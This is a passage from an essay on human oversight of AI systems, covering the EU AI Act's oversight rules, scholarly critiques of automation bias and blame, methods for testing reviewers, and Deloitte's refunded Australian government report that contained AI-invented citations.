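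Outsourcing rules make a firm responsible for its vendor, but mostly leave open how much a person must check. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses human oversight directly. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used for recruitment, education, policing, border control, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

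- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system safely.

Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, an organisation using a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act can also cover a company outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. An Indian vendor that screens job applicants for a German client could therefore have duties of its own.

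Article 14 is unusual for a law in mentioning automation bias, but being aware of the bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the experiments described earlier, people followed an AI's mistakes even after forming their own view. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These requirements do not apply yet. Article 14 was due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to Cooley, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. A vendor could therefore complete a one-year contract before Article 14 applied to it.

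Most outsourced coding will remain outside Article 14 even then, because the Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose, and writing software is not on its list of high-risk uses. If a vendor's agent writes an AI credit-scoring system for a bank, that system may be high-risk, in which case the bank's staff must be able to oversee its scores. Writing that system doesn't make the agent high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't require anyone to review the agent's code.

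Much outsourced office work, including ordinary content moderation, also falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk list. The list's insurance category covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so an agent that decides storm claims on houses would normally fall outside it. The homeowner still has some protection, because EU data-protection law restricts significant decisions made entirely by automated means.

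### Whether oversight rules can make things worse

The researcher Ben Green doubts that rules of this kind work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to do the oversight expected of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty or controversial systems seem acceptable, because officials can point to a human safeguard that doesn't work.

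Medicare's WISeR pilot lets AI vendors take part in decisions but requires a clinician to review every refusal, which makes the vendors' involvement easier to defend. That defence is sound if the clinicians catch most wrongful refusals, but if they approve nearly everything the AI recommends, the rule does not protect patients, even though it reassures them.

Green proposes that a government agency first justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then get to review that case before the agency could go ahead. This would move the burden of proof to the agency from critics, who would otherwise have to show that oversight fails.

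One objection is that Green's first claim is too general. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey found much weaker evidence of automation bias among experts doing their own kind of work, so a clinician with enough time may be a real safeguard. Another is that abolishing a weak oversight rule could leave patients worse off if the agency kept using the AI. A person who catches one wrongful refusal in five still helps some patients, and can explain a decision or hear an objection. Neither argument justifies assuming that oversight works, but both make it more important to measure how well each arrangement performs.

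### When the nearest person takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By absorbing the blame, the person protects the reputation of the technology and of the companies behind it.

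One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators received much of the blame, although the design of the control room had misled them.

A checker at a vendor could end up in the same position. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a storm claim, and a checker with 200 decisions to review approves the refusal in two minutes. The log records the checker's name, but not the names of the manager who set the quota or the engineer who decided which documents the checker would see. Investigators who start from the log may conclude that the checker was careless and look no further. The contract exception for errors that the client's staff approved can shift the loss between companies in much the same way.

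Elish's argument rests on a few well-documented accidents, so it shows that the person nearest an accident can be blamed unfairly, but not how often this happens. Sometimes that person really was careless. A fair investigation would therefore establish whether they had the information, time and authority to prevent the error.

Under Britain's Senior Managers Regime, regulators can already penalise a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to ensure that TSB properly supervised the outsourced part of a computer migration. The migration went badly wrong in 2018 and disrupted customers' banking. A senior manager who can be fined personally has a reason to find out whether the vendor's checkers have time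 to do their job.

### How to test human oversight before relying on it

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs enough power to change what the system does, access to the relevant information, self-control and the right intentions. An exhausted checker may lack self-control in this sense, and one whose pay depends on meeting a quota may have the wrong intentions.

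These conditions help in designing a job, but a trial is better evidence of how well someone does it. Before letting an agent refuse claims subject to human approval, an insurer could test reviewers on 400 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows, including 100 that the agent wrongly refused. Two similar groups would review the claims, but only one would see the agent's decisions.

Suppose reviewers who can't see the agent's decisions catch 60 of the 100 wrongful refusals, and reviewers who can see the decisions catch 30. If reviewers will see the agent's decisions in practice, the second figure is the relevant one. The insurer could then repeat the trial with reviewers who record their own view before seeing the agent's decision. It would also need to count how many correct refusals each group overturned.

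A short trial can't show whether reviewers stay alert, so the insurer would need to keep planting errors after the system went live. A regulator could make approval depend on the results. That would answer much of Green's criticism, since the agency or company would have to show that its reviewers catch errors instead of just naming someone as the reviewer.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

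A 2025 consulting report is an unusually well-documented case of failed checks. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the computer system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Deloitte delivered the final report on 4 July 2025.

The report cited books and articles that don't exist. It also quoted two sentences from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, identify Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who researches health and welfare law, as the person who told journalists about the errors. A reporter contacted the department and Deloitte on 22 August, seven weeks after delivery.

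The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse the system's code. In a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025), Deloitte said the errors came from other uses of AI. Near the end of the project, its staff had used AI tools to complete and format citations and to shorten a summary of the court case. The corrected report disclosed the use of AI for code analysis, but Deloitte's list of changes doesn't mention disclosing these other uses.

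Several people had checked the report, according to that letter and to two sets of files released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025).

| Check | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's staff review the AI's output before delivery | Some errors | Invented sources and the invented quotation |
| A department official comments on the draft, 1 July | Broken links in 11 footnotes and three page-numbering problems | Any invented sources already in the draft |
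| Deloitte looks again after the reporter's first query, 22 August | Errors in the sources the reporter had listed | The invented quotation, which the reporter raised five days later |
| Deloitte's chief risk officer directs a full review, completed by 26 September | Faulty citations and errors in the court summary | At least some of what needed correcting in February 2026 |

The official had evidently tried the links, but that would not catch an invented book cited without one. The official also had little time, because the department's comments were due the next day. Deloitte may have added some of the false citations after that draft.

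Even checking every reference did not catch every error. In a spreadsheet in the department's files, many references are marked as needing review, but two footnotes citing the same work are accepted even though one places it in a book and the other in a journal. The department corrected the report again in February 2026 (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025).

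Deloitte gave different accounts of its checks. In its September letter, it said that staff had reviewed the AI's output but missed some errors. In an apology the following month, its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). These accounts could both be true if the review took place but fell short of the firm's rules. Deloitte also claimed to have told the department what caused the errors, but a senior official wrote in a letter that the firm had never informed the department that AI was responsible (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025).

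Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the fee. It stood by its findings, and the department kept the recommendations. Rudge argued that nobody could trust the recommendations because Deloitte had used AI for the core analysis. The false citations are a good reason to check the code analysis, which correcting footnotes doesn't do, although they don't prove that the analysis was wrong.

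The partner responsible was leaving the firm by December 2025, according to an Australian Financial Review article reproduced in Media Dragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). The department's head also believed that Deloitte had disciplined staff for failing to vet the AI's output. This only partly fits Elish's argument, because Deloitte's team, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, could have discovered the problem by looking up the books. But punishing individuals doesn't explain why the firm's review process let the report through. More usefully, the Department of Finance asked Deloitte how it knew that its other work didn't contain similar undetected errors.

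A similar failure came to light in Western Australia a year later. The state government sought a refund from Deloitte for an AI-aided report on merging universities that contained false references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026). Internet users had found the errors, according to Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026). In November the state suspended Deloitte from government work, according to Cedar News' *Debacle Reported by Deloitte suspended by WA government after AI* (2026).

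Outsiders could find the errors in both cases because the governments had published the reports. The public can't look up the sources behind a bank's private code or an insurer's refusal letters, so similar mistakes there could last much longer than seven weeks.
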